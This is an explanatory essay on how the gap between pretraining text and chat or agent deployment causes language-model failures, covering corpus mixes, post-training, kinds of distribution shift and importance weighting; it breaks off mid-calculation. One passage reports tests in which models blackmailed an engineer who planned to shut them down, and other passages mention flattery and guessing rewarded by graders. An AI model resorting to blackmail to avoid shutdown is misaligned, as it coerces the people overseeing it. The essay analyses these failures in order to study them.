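# The mismatch between pretraining text and deployment as a source of AI misbehaviour

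## What pretraining teaches and what a chat assistant is asked to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on trillions of words of general text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then deploy it as a chat assistant that answers people's questions or as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Web pages, research papers and source code seldom resemble these situations, and some researchers attribute part of AI misbehaviour, such as harmful advice or a chatbot slipping out of its role, to this mismatch.

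### The training objective

A model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or a fragment of one. At every position in the corpus it gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to raise that probability. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th token and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. Even so, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes most of modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from the single process of training a predictor on a very large corpus.

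Every token has the same weight, 1/N, so a kind of text counts in proportion to its bulk. If one sorts the corpus into kinds k, with $w_k$ the share of tokens in each and $L_k$ the average loss on it, the same quantity reads

$$L(\theta) = \sum_k w_k\, L_k(\theta)$$

What a model learns from one kind of text often helps it predict another, as textbooks help with encyclopedias. The weight given to each kind in training matters most where the same opening words lead to different continuations in different kinds of text. The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each continuation matches how often it follows that opening in the corpus. The base model, meaning the model before post-training, is therefore an approximate record of which continuations tend to follow which openings.

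In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The newer models know far more about which continuations are likely, but pretraining still hasn't taught them which ones a user would want.

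### What the corpus contains

The fullest public account of a recent corpus comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released every document behind its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give this composition for the first stage of training:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
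| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Preprints in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

There are about 1,800 web tokens here for each Wikipedia token, so lowering the loss per token on web pages by 0.001 reduces the total loss as much as lowering it on Wikipedia by 1.8. Other recent recipes are broadly similar. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 10.6 trillion tokens of web text and general knowledge, code, and mathematics. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 80% web data. Its developers set each source's share in proportion to its size on disk.

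Most developers intervene more than that. The table shows that Ettinger and colleagues included code and mathematics several times over in Olmo 3's training data. They also filtered their web pages and removed duplicates, which cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion. They then used a classifier to score these for quality and included the best-scoring pages up to seven times.

The positive examples used to train that quality classifier included conversations between people and chatbots. This is not unique to Olmo 3. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note in *Organize the Web* that another well-known filter learned to favour text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. So the corpus already leans slightly towards chat, but only in that the filters favour web pages written somewhat as a chatbot would write them.

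Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer pairs and dialogues from the first stage of Olmo 3's training for two practical reasons. There is too little of this material to matter among trillions of tokens, even with synthetic text added. It also affects benchmark scores so strongly that including it would make other data sources harder to compare. Neither reason implies that early exposure to dialogue would do harm.

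### One question, several continuations

Suppose someone types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" On the web, that question could open many kinds of page. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 formats, including FAQs, comment sections, question-and-answer forums and encyclopedia-style articles. The text after the question would differ by format, as these invented examples show.

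| Format | A plausible continuation |
|---|---|
| FAQ | "Can I drink alcohol with my tablets? Can I take them at night? What if I miss a dose?" |
| Comment section | One poster has done it for years, another calls that reckless, and the two fall out over whose doctor knows better. |
| Question-and-answer forum | A username, a date, and a single reply from a stranger: "Yes, you'll be fine." |
| Encyclopedia-style article | "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and may weaken the effect of some medicines that lower it." |

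A good assistant would say that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can strain the kidneys when taken with some common tablets. It would ask which tablets the person takes and suggest checking with a pharmacist first. The encyclopedia article comes closest, but it isn't addressed to a particular person and can't ask which tablets they take. The forum reply answers the question directly, but its answer is dangerous for some patients.

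One can write the base model's behaviour as a mixture. With x for the question, y for a continuation and f for the format,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_f p(f \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, f)$$

This sum helps show why a bare question, which leaves the format open, spreads the probability over everything in the table. The network need not compute the sum explicitly.

Real base models behave like this. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, prints the output of Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, before and after post-training. Asked to list three causes of the First World War, the base model produced a fragment of a homework-help site, with usernames, timestamps and a heading that announced one answer. Each prompt was run three times at a very low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely token nearly every time. The examples therefore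 show where most of the probability lies, but reveal little about how widely the rest spreads. Low temperature also encourages the repetition loops that the page reports.

A small change to the prompt can change how a base model continues it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Putting "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it makes the text look like a dialogue, so the model gives the right answer and then writes the user's next question. Modern assistants grew out of this trick. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes them as language models that complete the assistant's turns in such a dialogue, in the voice of a character, or persona.

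The framing sets the format but doesn't specify what sort of assistant is speaking. For instance, it includes no instruction to refuse dangerous requests, and Understanding AI notes that base models will readily explain how to make methamphetamine.

### From base model to assistant

Developers close most of this gap with further training, which takes far less computation than training the base model. Ettinger and colleagues put base-model training at over 90% of their total computation. For their largest model, that phase took about 47 days, and turning the result into a reasoning assistant took about nine more.

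Midtraining comes first. It keeps the next-token loss but switches to a smaller, more selective mix of data. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. About 6% of them were instructions with responses and about 8% were worked reasoning, while roughly a third remained web pages and PDFs so that the model would not drift too far from its earlier training data. Some developers use a much larger share of instruction-style data. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that this share rose from zero in the first stage of pretraining to 13% in the second and 41% in the third.

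Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) argue in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that midtraining leaves a model closer to where post-training will take it. In experiments on models of up to one billion parameters, they found clear gains for code and mathematics, which differ greatly from ordinary web text. Adding instructions to the midtraining mix hardly changed the later loss on a small set of chat-style demonstrations. This is weak evidence against teaching chat early, because the instructions made up only 5% of the mix and came largely from templates built around older benchmark tasks.

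In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts and train it to predict the responses they want. This is still imitation, but of a far narrower set of texts.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work of early 2022, which led to ChatGPT, 40 contractors ranked candidate answers, and OpenAI then trained the model to produce answers like those they ranked higher. Some newer methods train the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to predict the ratings.

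In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying text, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a calculation is right or a piece of code passes its tests.

All these later stages, and all use of the finished assistant, rely on a chat template, the fixed format in which software passes a conversation to the model. The template puts a marker at the start and end of each turn. For the ibuprofen question, the model would receive a system turn containing the developer's general instructions, a user turn containing the question, and then the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes from there until it produces a closing marker, and the software then stops it and waits for the user.

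These markers are usually special tokens that don't occur in the pretraining text. When Ettinger and colleagues put them into midtraining data, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had begun to include the markers in its answers, which mostly broke the software that reads those answers. With ordinary words in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02, so the dialogue layout did little harm by itself. The team chose to separate messages with blank lines and left the markers for supervised fine-tuning.

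### P and Q

Two letters make the comparison easier to state. Let P be the distribution of pretraining text, so that a draw from P is a random passage from the corpus. Let Q be the deployment distribution: the range and frequency of inputs the model meets in use. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the loss that pretraining brings down is an average over P:

$$J_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

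A low value means that the model predicts well on average over texts like those in the corpus. It may still predict poorly on inputs that are common under Q but rare under P. Even where it predicts well, the usual continuation under P may not be the response a user should get. The mismatch can therefore be in the inputs or in the responses.

Q has also changed. A few years ago it consisted mainly of short questions, and thousands of forums contain something like the ibuprofen exchange. People now hold single conversations that last for weeks. The first stage of Olmo 3's training used windows of 8,192 tokens, and only a brief final phase of base training extended them to 65,536, with long scientific PDFs as a main source. A model trained this way learns to handle long inputs in large part from papers, which have no second speaker who grows steadily more upset or more convinced of a delusion.

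Agentic work is even further from the pretraining corpus than chat is. Willison (2026) quotes a review of OpenAI's model Astra 6.2 by the developer Theo Browne, who had told the model to make a new level for a video game. It worked for two hours, managing a set of subordinate agents, then stopped to ask Browne which of two video files one of its own reviewers would write. Browne had no way of knowing. The failure was harmless, but it shows how a model can end up in a situation for which forum threads and encyclopedia articles offer almost no precedent.

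How much of the misbehaviour of deployed systems comes from the gap between P and Q, and could developers close that gap by changing P? *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an optimistic answer to the second question. According to its abstract, developers usually introduce the assistant's identity and values after pretraining, when the model's habits have already formed, which can leave the values superficial. On that view, developers should include text about well-behaved assistants in the corpus from the start.

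But some failures clearly have another origin. The University of New Mexico page traces flattery in chatbots to preference training. If the people who rate answers prefer agreement to correction, the model learns to agree. A corpus full of candid assistants might give the model a better starting point, but the raters would still push it toward agreement. To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers have to change P, hold post-training fixed, and see which failures go away.

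## Four ways the two distributions can differ

To see where P and Q come apart, it helps to split each text into a prompt x and a response y. The probability of the pair then has two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x), \qquad Q(x,y) = Q(x)\,Q(y \mid x)$$

P(x) is how often a prompt occurs in the corpus, and P(y | x) is how often each continuation follows it there. Q(x) is how often the prompt reaches the deployed model. Q(y | x) represents the responses a good assistant would give, which people have to decide because they cannot observe them as they can the other three quantities.

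This notation gives four kinds of mismatch:

| Mismatch | Definition | Failure to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | $Q(x) \neq P(x)$, but $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$ | Poor answers to unusual prompts, which improve when someone rewords the prompt | More training on the rare prompts, or a more familiar prompt |
| Response shift | $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$ | Answers typical of the corpus but wrong for the user | Training on different responses |
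| Missing support | $Q(x) > 0$ where $P(x) = 0$ | Erratic behaviour in situations the corpus lacks | New data written for those situations |
| Self-generated inputs | x includes the model's own earlier output | Early guesses that harden into assumptions | Correcting the model on text it has produced |

Imagine a model that predicts the corpus perfectly, so that its probabilities equal P(y | x) for every prompt that occurs there. Input shift would do this model no harm, because it would handle rare prompts as well as common ones. Response shift would remain in full. Its cost, averaged over the prompts in deployment, is

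$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The model's parameters don't appear in this expression, so better prediction of the same corpus can't reduce it.

### Input shift

Input shift (called covariate shift in statistics) matters in practice because real models fit common prompts more closely than rare ones. A typical sign is that a model answers one wording of a prompt badly and another well.

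Random digits are a small example. The web contains long tables of them, and the best prediction for the next digit in such a table is a probability of one tenth for each. A chat user's request for a single random digit is a very different context. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and Qwen models for a digit from 0 to 9, one per call, and the answers clustered heavily on a few digits. When the prompt listed all the earlier draws, the same models produced digits that were close to uniform.

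This can matter in practice. Gu and colleagues also told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. If the choice were truly random, an attacker who knows the odds should succeed 75% of the time. Against the three models, the attacker succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

Asking a model for many numbers at once also makes the counts more even, but the draws still aren't random. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for ten numbers between 0 and 10. The post-trained models most often produced lists with no repeats, whereas a random list most often contains three.

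Post-training also seems to cause much of the skew. Gu and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model gave every digit a probability between about 6% and 14%, while the reasoning model built on it put 69% on the digit 3. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed the probabilities directly for 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and the tuned model was less uniform in every pair. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that the share of probability OLMo-2 put on the wrong answers rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive post-training stages. Further pretraining on code, in a different model family, did not cause a similar increase.

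The model still has the knowledge. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole distribution, the error was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time. So the example shows that a new prompt can recover an ability, but it is poor evidence that web text caused the original failure.

Long conversations are a more important case. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) placed each request from AlpacaEval, a standard set of chat instructions, at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns on related topics. Every request makes sense by itself, so adding the conversation changes the input but leaves the right answer roughly the same. GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant turns, which kept the tested models' own mistakes out of the comparison. A judge model then compared each model's answer in the conversation with its answer to the same request alone.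 A score below 50% means the conversation made the answers worse.

| Model | Win rate of the answer in conversation over the model's own stand-alone answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Qwen 3 8B was the only one of ten models to score above 50%. Graf and colleagues attribute the low scores to training recipes that consist mostly of single-turn examples. When they fine-tuned an Olmo 3 7B model on 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, its score rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its results on instruction-following and general knowledge tests each fell by about five points. When they instead added 20,000 conversations to preference training, the score rose from 35.0% to 44.2% without those drops.

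But much of the benefit may come from extra chat data of any kind. In one version of the fine-tuning experiment, the score reached 41.9% with full conversations and 40.2% with the same conversations cut to a single user turn. The later turns helped more on another measure, which compared the models' in-conversation answers with GPT-4's stand-alone answers. The scores on that measure were 20.7% with all turns and 16.9% with one.

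The problem here again comes mostly from post-training data. Adding a few thousand conversations to that data also takes far fewer resources than changing the pretraining corpus.

### Response shift

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes input shift from response shift using two kinds of wrong answer. GPT-3 gave 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. It hadn't learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor would get the answer right. The largest GPT-3 model also said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. People often write this, so the training objective favours it. The paper calls such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that have a high probability under the training distribution.

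TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 gave a dull but true answer to the question about smashing a mirror, saying that the mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

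Response shift predicts this pattern, since a better model of the corpus reproduces its errors more faithfully. But the test favoured this result, because Lin and colleagues wrote over half of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. The 58% is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-3 was truthful in ordinary use.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human baseline on a version with two options per question. Larger models no longer did worse, even among base models. One possible reason is that stronger base models are better at recognising that a prompt laid out as a serious quiz should be followed by a correct answer. Developers also now filter their corpora more heavily.

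Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so much of the chat models' truthfulness appears to come from post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that preference-based methods reduce the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. We would expect post-training to help with response shift, because the developer shows or rewards a different answer to the same question.

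Recent scores on this benchmark should be read with some caution. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, using only features such as negation, hedging and length. Some misconceptions also persist in particular subjects. *When Machines Get It Wrong* reports that language models gave wrong answers to 44.8% of items about autism, compared with 36.2% for people. The best of those models was GPT-4, which is now old.

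### Missing support

If a prompt never occurs in the corpus, P(x) is zero and P(y | x) is zero divided by zero. Pretraining then places no direct constraint on the response, and the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from other text.

This definition is useful when applied to the parts of a prompt. Applied to whole prompts, it covers almost every long one, since nearly all of them are unique. A new question about ibuprofen uses familiar words in a familiar arrangement. The chat template's role markers are unfamiliar because the model has had no chance to learn what they mean. Tool calls are partly familiar, since the corpus contains plenty of code and log files but few records of an assistant that issues a command, reads the result and decides whether it has permission to continue.

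The likely failures here are erratic ones, such as stray markers in an answer or an invented tool result. There are no existing documents to repeat or upweight, so someone has to write or generate examples. A little training can teach a model a simple format. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B, at its default settings, opens its turn with the marker for a reasoning block with a probability of 0.99965, although ordinary web text would not teach it to do so. Situations are harder to supply than formats, because developers have to think of them first.

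### Self-generated inputs

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. But in the corpus, all the earlier text came from somebody else, who may have known things the text doesn't mention. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to explain why this difference matters.

There are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let θ be the box that holds the prize, with a probability of one half for each. An expert who knows θ always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices a and their outcomes. The records don't include θ. The steps are then:

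1. While the model only watches, it can't predict which box the expert will open, so P(a) = ½.
2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there. It predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.
3. Now the model plays. It picks a box by sampling from the same P(a), which amounts to tossing a coin.
4. It then updates on its own choice as if the expert had made it. It predicts a prize with certainty again, but the real chance is ½.

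The mistake is in the update. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action that the model itself has taken. An action chosen without knowledge of θ carries no information about θ, so the two cases need different rules:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The rule on the left, where ∝ means "is proportional to", is correct for the expert's choices, but applying it to the model's own choices produces an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

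A longer game shows how the error can compound. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records chooses the best machine with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Failing to win multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. Choosing a machine and losing therefore doubles the odds, so the model assigns a higher probability to that machine being the best after a loss.

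Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds under each rule. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with the mistaken rule, but with the do(a) rule it had found the best machine by the end of every run.

The same thing can happen in text. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. If a chatbot guesses "cheeseburgers", it may then treat its guess as a report from someone who looked when it predicts what comes next. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model removes this bias, but it becomes small when the rest of the conversation makes clear what the expert would have known.

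Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching as a remedy. The model acts, and an expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, while the interaction continues from the action the model took. Recorded text can't provide this, because once the model departs from the record, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own output, but usually with a score instead of an expert's answer.

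This problem often occurs alongside a simpler one, exposure bias. *Large Language Models Hallucination* explains that models train on other people's text but then have to continue their own, so an early mistake can compound. The model causes this input shift itself, because its errors lead to text unlike the corpus.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured a related effect in long, repetitive tasks, where a model's past errors made further errors more likely. Hiding older turns from the model improved its performance, though this works only for tasks that don't depend on those turns. Telling the model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less prone to the effect, but it disappeared when models reasoned before answering. A model's exposure to its own text is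 therefore a source of failure, but some models can overcome it with no change to the pretraining corpus.

### Cases that fit more than one kind

The four definitions can overlap. Suppose a user says the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mistake to the fact that text about short distances usually recommends walking, an association that outweighs the purpose of the trip. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

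This is probably an input shift, though it resembles response shift because the common answer is wrong. That answer is common only after part of the prompt. A sensible person replying to the whole question would say "drive", so P(y | x) is probably fine and the model has estimated it badly because the combination of cues is rare. Training on more such combinations should help. The mirror question is different, because many people do follow that exact question with the superstition.

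Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem in which the more frequent association overrides the less frequent one. It assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't favour either cue, so it describes the failure better than it predicts when it will occur.

An agent that reads a threatening email is harder to classify. Say the agent manages a company's inbox and finds a message announcing that an engineer will shut it down, much as in the tests where some models resorted to blackmail. All four mismatches could contribute:

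- In thrillers, a threatened character with access to secrets tends to use them. A good assistant wouldn't, so the response has shifted.
- Accounts of office life in which someone receives such a message and does nothing dramatic may be rare in the corpus, which would be an input shift.
- The corpus has few or no examples of an AI system with live email tools, so support may be missing.
- The agent may already have written a note that calls the engineer an enemy, and it may then continue from the note as though an informed colleague had left it.

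Researchers could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They might retell the scene as plain prose. If a base model still continues it with blackmail, that would point to response shift. Removing the tool format while keeping the story would test for missing support. Researchers could also replace the agent's own notes with neutral ones to check the notes' effect. If several of these changes reduce the blackmail, the failure has several causes, and a single remedy may only make it less frequent.

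### Faulty rewards and misgeneralised goals

Some failures would occur even if P and Q were identical. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated base model will make errors on arbitrary facts even when its corpus contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthday questions. The model can't infer a birthday from a pattern, and one mention isn't enough to learn it.

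Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist because of grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability c of being right then earns c points on average, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the average would be c − (1 − c), and guessing would be better only when c exceeded one half. The usual scoring is a faulty reward, like that given by raters who prefer agreement to correction. The model may already be able to express doubt, and new pretraining data won't fix the scoring.

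A goal that generalises wrongly is easier to confuse with input shift, because both failures appear when the inputs change. Suppose a customer-service agent trains only on cases where the correct refund also pleases the customer. The reward is accurate in every case, but the agent could learn either "give the correct refund" or "please the customer". Then a customer demands money they aren't owed. Under ordinary input shift, the agent would handle this unfamiliar case clumsily, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would handle it skilfully and pay out. The developer can't separate the two goals by adding more cases of the old kind, because both goals lead to the same refund in all of them. Training needs cases where the goals conflict and the correct refund is rewarded.

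### Why chat is mainly a response shift

Most questions people ask a chatbot closely resemble questions on the web, but the text that follows them there is often not the response a user should get. For ordinary chat, then, P and Q differ mainly in the responses. The other mismatches probably matter more for agents, which condition on longer stretches of their own output and work in settings that are rarely described in the corpus.

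Whether the shift is in the inputs depends on how much context counts as part of x. If the right answer is already in the corpus, a prompt such as "a careful pharmacist replies" could bring it out, and the shift could then be described as one in the inputs. But users don't supply that description. A developer has to decide that the pharmacist should answer rather than the stranger on the forum, and this is a decision about y. A prompt also isn't always enough, since GPT-3 scored only 58% even when encouraged to be truthful.

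The usual remedy for covariate shift is to give each training example an importance weight, Q(x)/P(x), so that prompts common in deployment count for more. This can help a model that fits those prompts poorly. But the weight depends only on x, so it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose the corpus contains 40 replies to the ibuprofen question, of which 30 say "you'll be fine" and 10 ask which tablets the person takes. With a weight of 100, they count as 3,000 and 1,000. The question now has more influence on training, but the model still learns to answer "you'll be fine" three times out of four.

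## Importance weighting and its limits

Importance weighting lets a developer who has samples only from P estimate a model's loss under Q and train the model to reduce that loss. But the model still learns to respond to each prompt as the corpus does.

### The identity and its conditions

Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's loss on a prompt x with response y. The average loss under Q is a sum over all such pairs. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x, y) turns it into an average under P:

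$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[w\,\ell]$$

The importance weight of a pair (x, y) is the ratio w = Q(x, y)/P(x, y), so a pair that is three times as common in deployment as in the corpus counts three times. The weights average to 1 under P because the probabilities under Q add up to 1. Giving some text more weight therefore means giving other text less.

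The identity holds only if P gives nonzero probability to every pair that has nonzero probability under Q. Reweighting a corpus that contains no agent sessions can't make it represent a deployment that includes them. The weighted average leaves those sessions out, and the result doesn't reveal the omission.

Weights that depend on the prompt alone need one more condition. The full weight is a product of two ratios:

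$$w(x,y) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\cdot\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The second ratio equals 1 for every pair only under input shift. If the responses differ too, weighting by Q(x)/P(x) gives the loss on deployment prompts paired with corpus responses, rather than with the responses wanted in deployment.

The developer also has to know the weights. For text, that would mean estimating how probable each document is under future use, which nobody can observe before the model's release. Developers usually weight whole sources instead, such as code or academic papers. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes one common way of choosing these weights by training small models on different mixtures and applying the results to the large run. The survey also treats data selection as a special case of weighting, in which a rejected document has a weight of zero.

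### Which models need the correction

Whether training should use the weights depends on the model, as Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. If the model can represent the true conditional distribution of y given x, unweighted training is the best choice in the limit of a large sample, even though it reduces the loss under the wrong distribution. Otherwise, the best weight in that limit is the density ratio Q(x)/P(x).

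A case with two prompts shows why. Suppose each prompt has "yes" or "no" as its answer:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Share of the training data | 90% | 10% |
| Share of deployment | 10% | 90% |
| Importance weight | 0.11 | 9 |

Suppose prompt A makes up 90% of the training data but only 10% of deployment, prompt B makes up the rest of each, and the correct probability of "yes" is 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. A model too simple to tell A from B has to give both the same probability. Unweighted training gives the average in the training data, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, which is far off for B. Training weighted to match deployment gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which is worse for A but much better overall in deployment. A model that can tell the prompts apart learns 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, with or without weights.

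Tian (2024) sets out the general argument in *Lecture 3*. For any single prompt, the true distribution has the lowest expected log loss, and any other distribution has a higher expected loss, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If a model can match the true distribution on every prompt at once, doing so therefore minimizes its average loss, however often each prompt occurs.

Both results concern the limit of large samples. With a moderate sample, Shimodaira found that the best weights lie between uniform weights and the full density ratio. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to finite samples. It proves that for a broad class of models able to represent the truth, no method can improve on unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case, once the sample is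 large enough. This holds even when the density ratio is unbounded. For models that can't represent the truth, the paper proves that weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases.

Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to count as "approximately" well specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, are more cautious. They studied kernel ridge regression, which can produce anything from simple linear models to highly flexible ones, depending on a chosen function called the kernel. Even a highly flexible model can be misspecified, for example if it can produce only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. When the model is misspecified, the fitted function approaches the best available approximation to the true function as the sample grows, but which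 approximation is best depends on the weights. Without weights, the fitted function approaches the best approximation for the training inputs.

Greater model capacity shrinks this difference but doesn't necessarily remove it. Importance weights should therefore affect a language model most where it still has to compromise between kinds of text.

### What the weights cost

An estimate can be right on average and still be very noisy. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, tied the noise to the average squared weight:

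$$D = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2], \qquad \mathrm{Var}_P(w) = D - 1$$

D equals 1 when P and Q are the same and grows as they become more different. It is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

Take one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent examples from P. Let R be the model's true loss under Q, $\hat{R}_w$ its weighted average loss on the examples, and M the largest possible weight. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

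$$R \le \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2D\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The true loss is unlikely to exceed the weighted estimate by much more than the square root of D/n. The term with M shrinks faster as n grows, so for a large sample the average squared weight, D, matters more than the largest weight, M. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound of similar form, so large errors of this kind can occur. The log loss of a language model has no upper limit, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly, but the dependence on D is still a useful guide.

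When the weights have no upper limit, Cortes and colleagues could still guarantee learning as long as D is finite, though at a slower rate. They illustrated what can go wrong with two bell curves centred at zero, a training curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a target curve with a standard deviation of 10. Few training points lie far from the centre, and they have to represent most of the target. In a sample of n points, the most extreme one has a weight of the order of $n^{0.99}$. For a million points that is nearly 900,000, when all the weights together should add up to about a million, so what the model learns may depend largely on a single example.

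In a related simulation, a classifier trained on data with 0.3 times the spread of the target data stayed close to 50% error, no better than chance, even with 5,000 examples. When the ratio was 0.75, just above the point at which D becomes finite in this case, the classifier learned fairly quickly.

The bound also suggests a simple way to express the cost. The last term is the same as it would be for n/D examples with equal weights. This is the usual formula for the effective sample size:

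$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]} = \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{Var}_P(w)}$$

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.5%, or 50 billion, are chat. A developer wants training to behave as though chat made up 90%. The weight on chat is 0.9/0.005 = 180, and the weight on everything else is 0.1/0.995 ≈ 0.1005. The average squared weight is then

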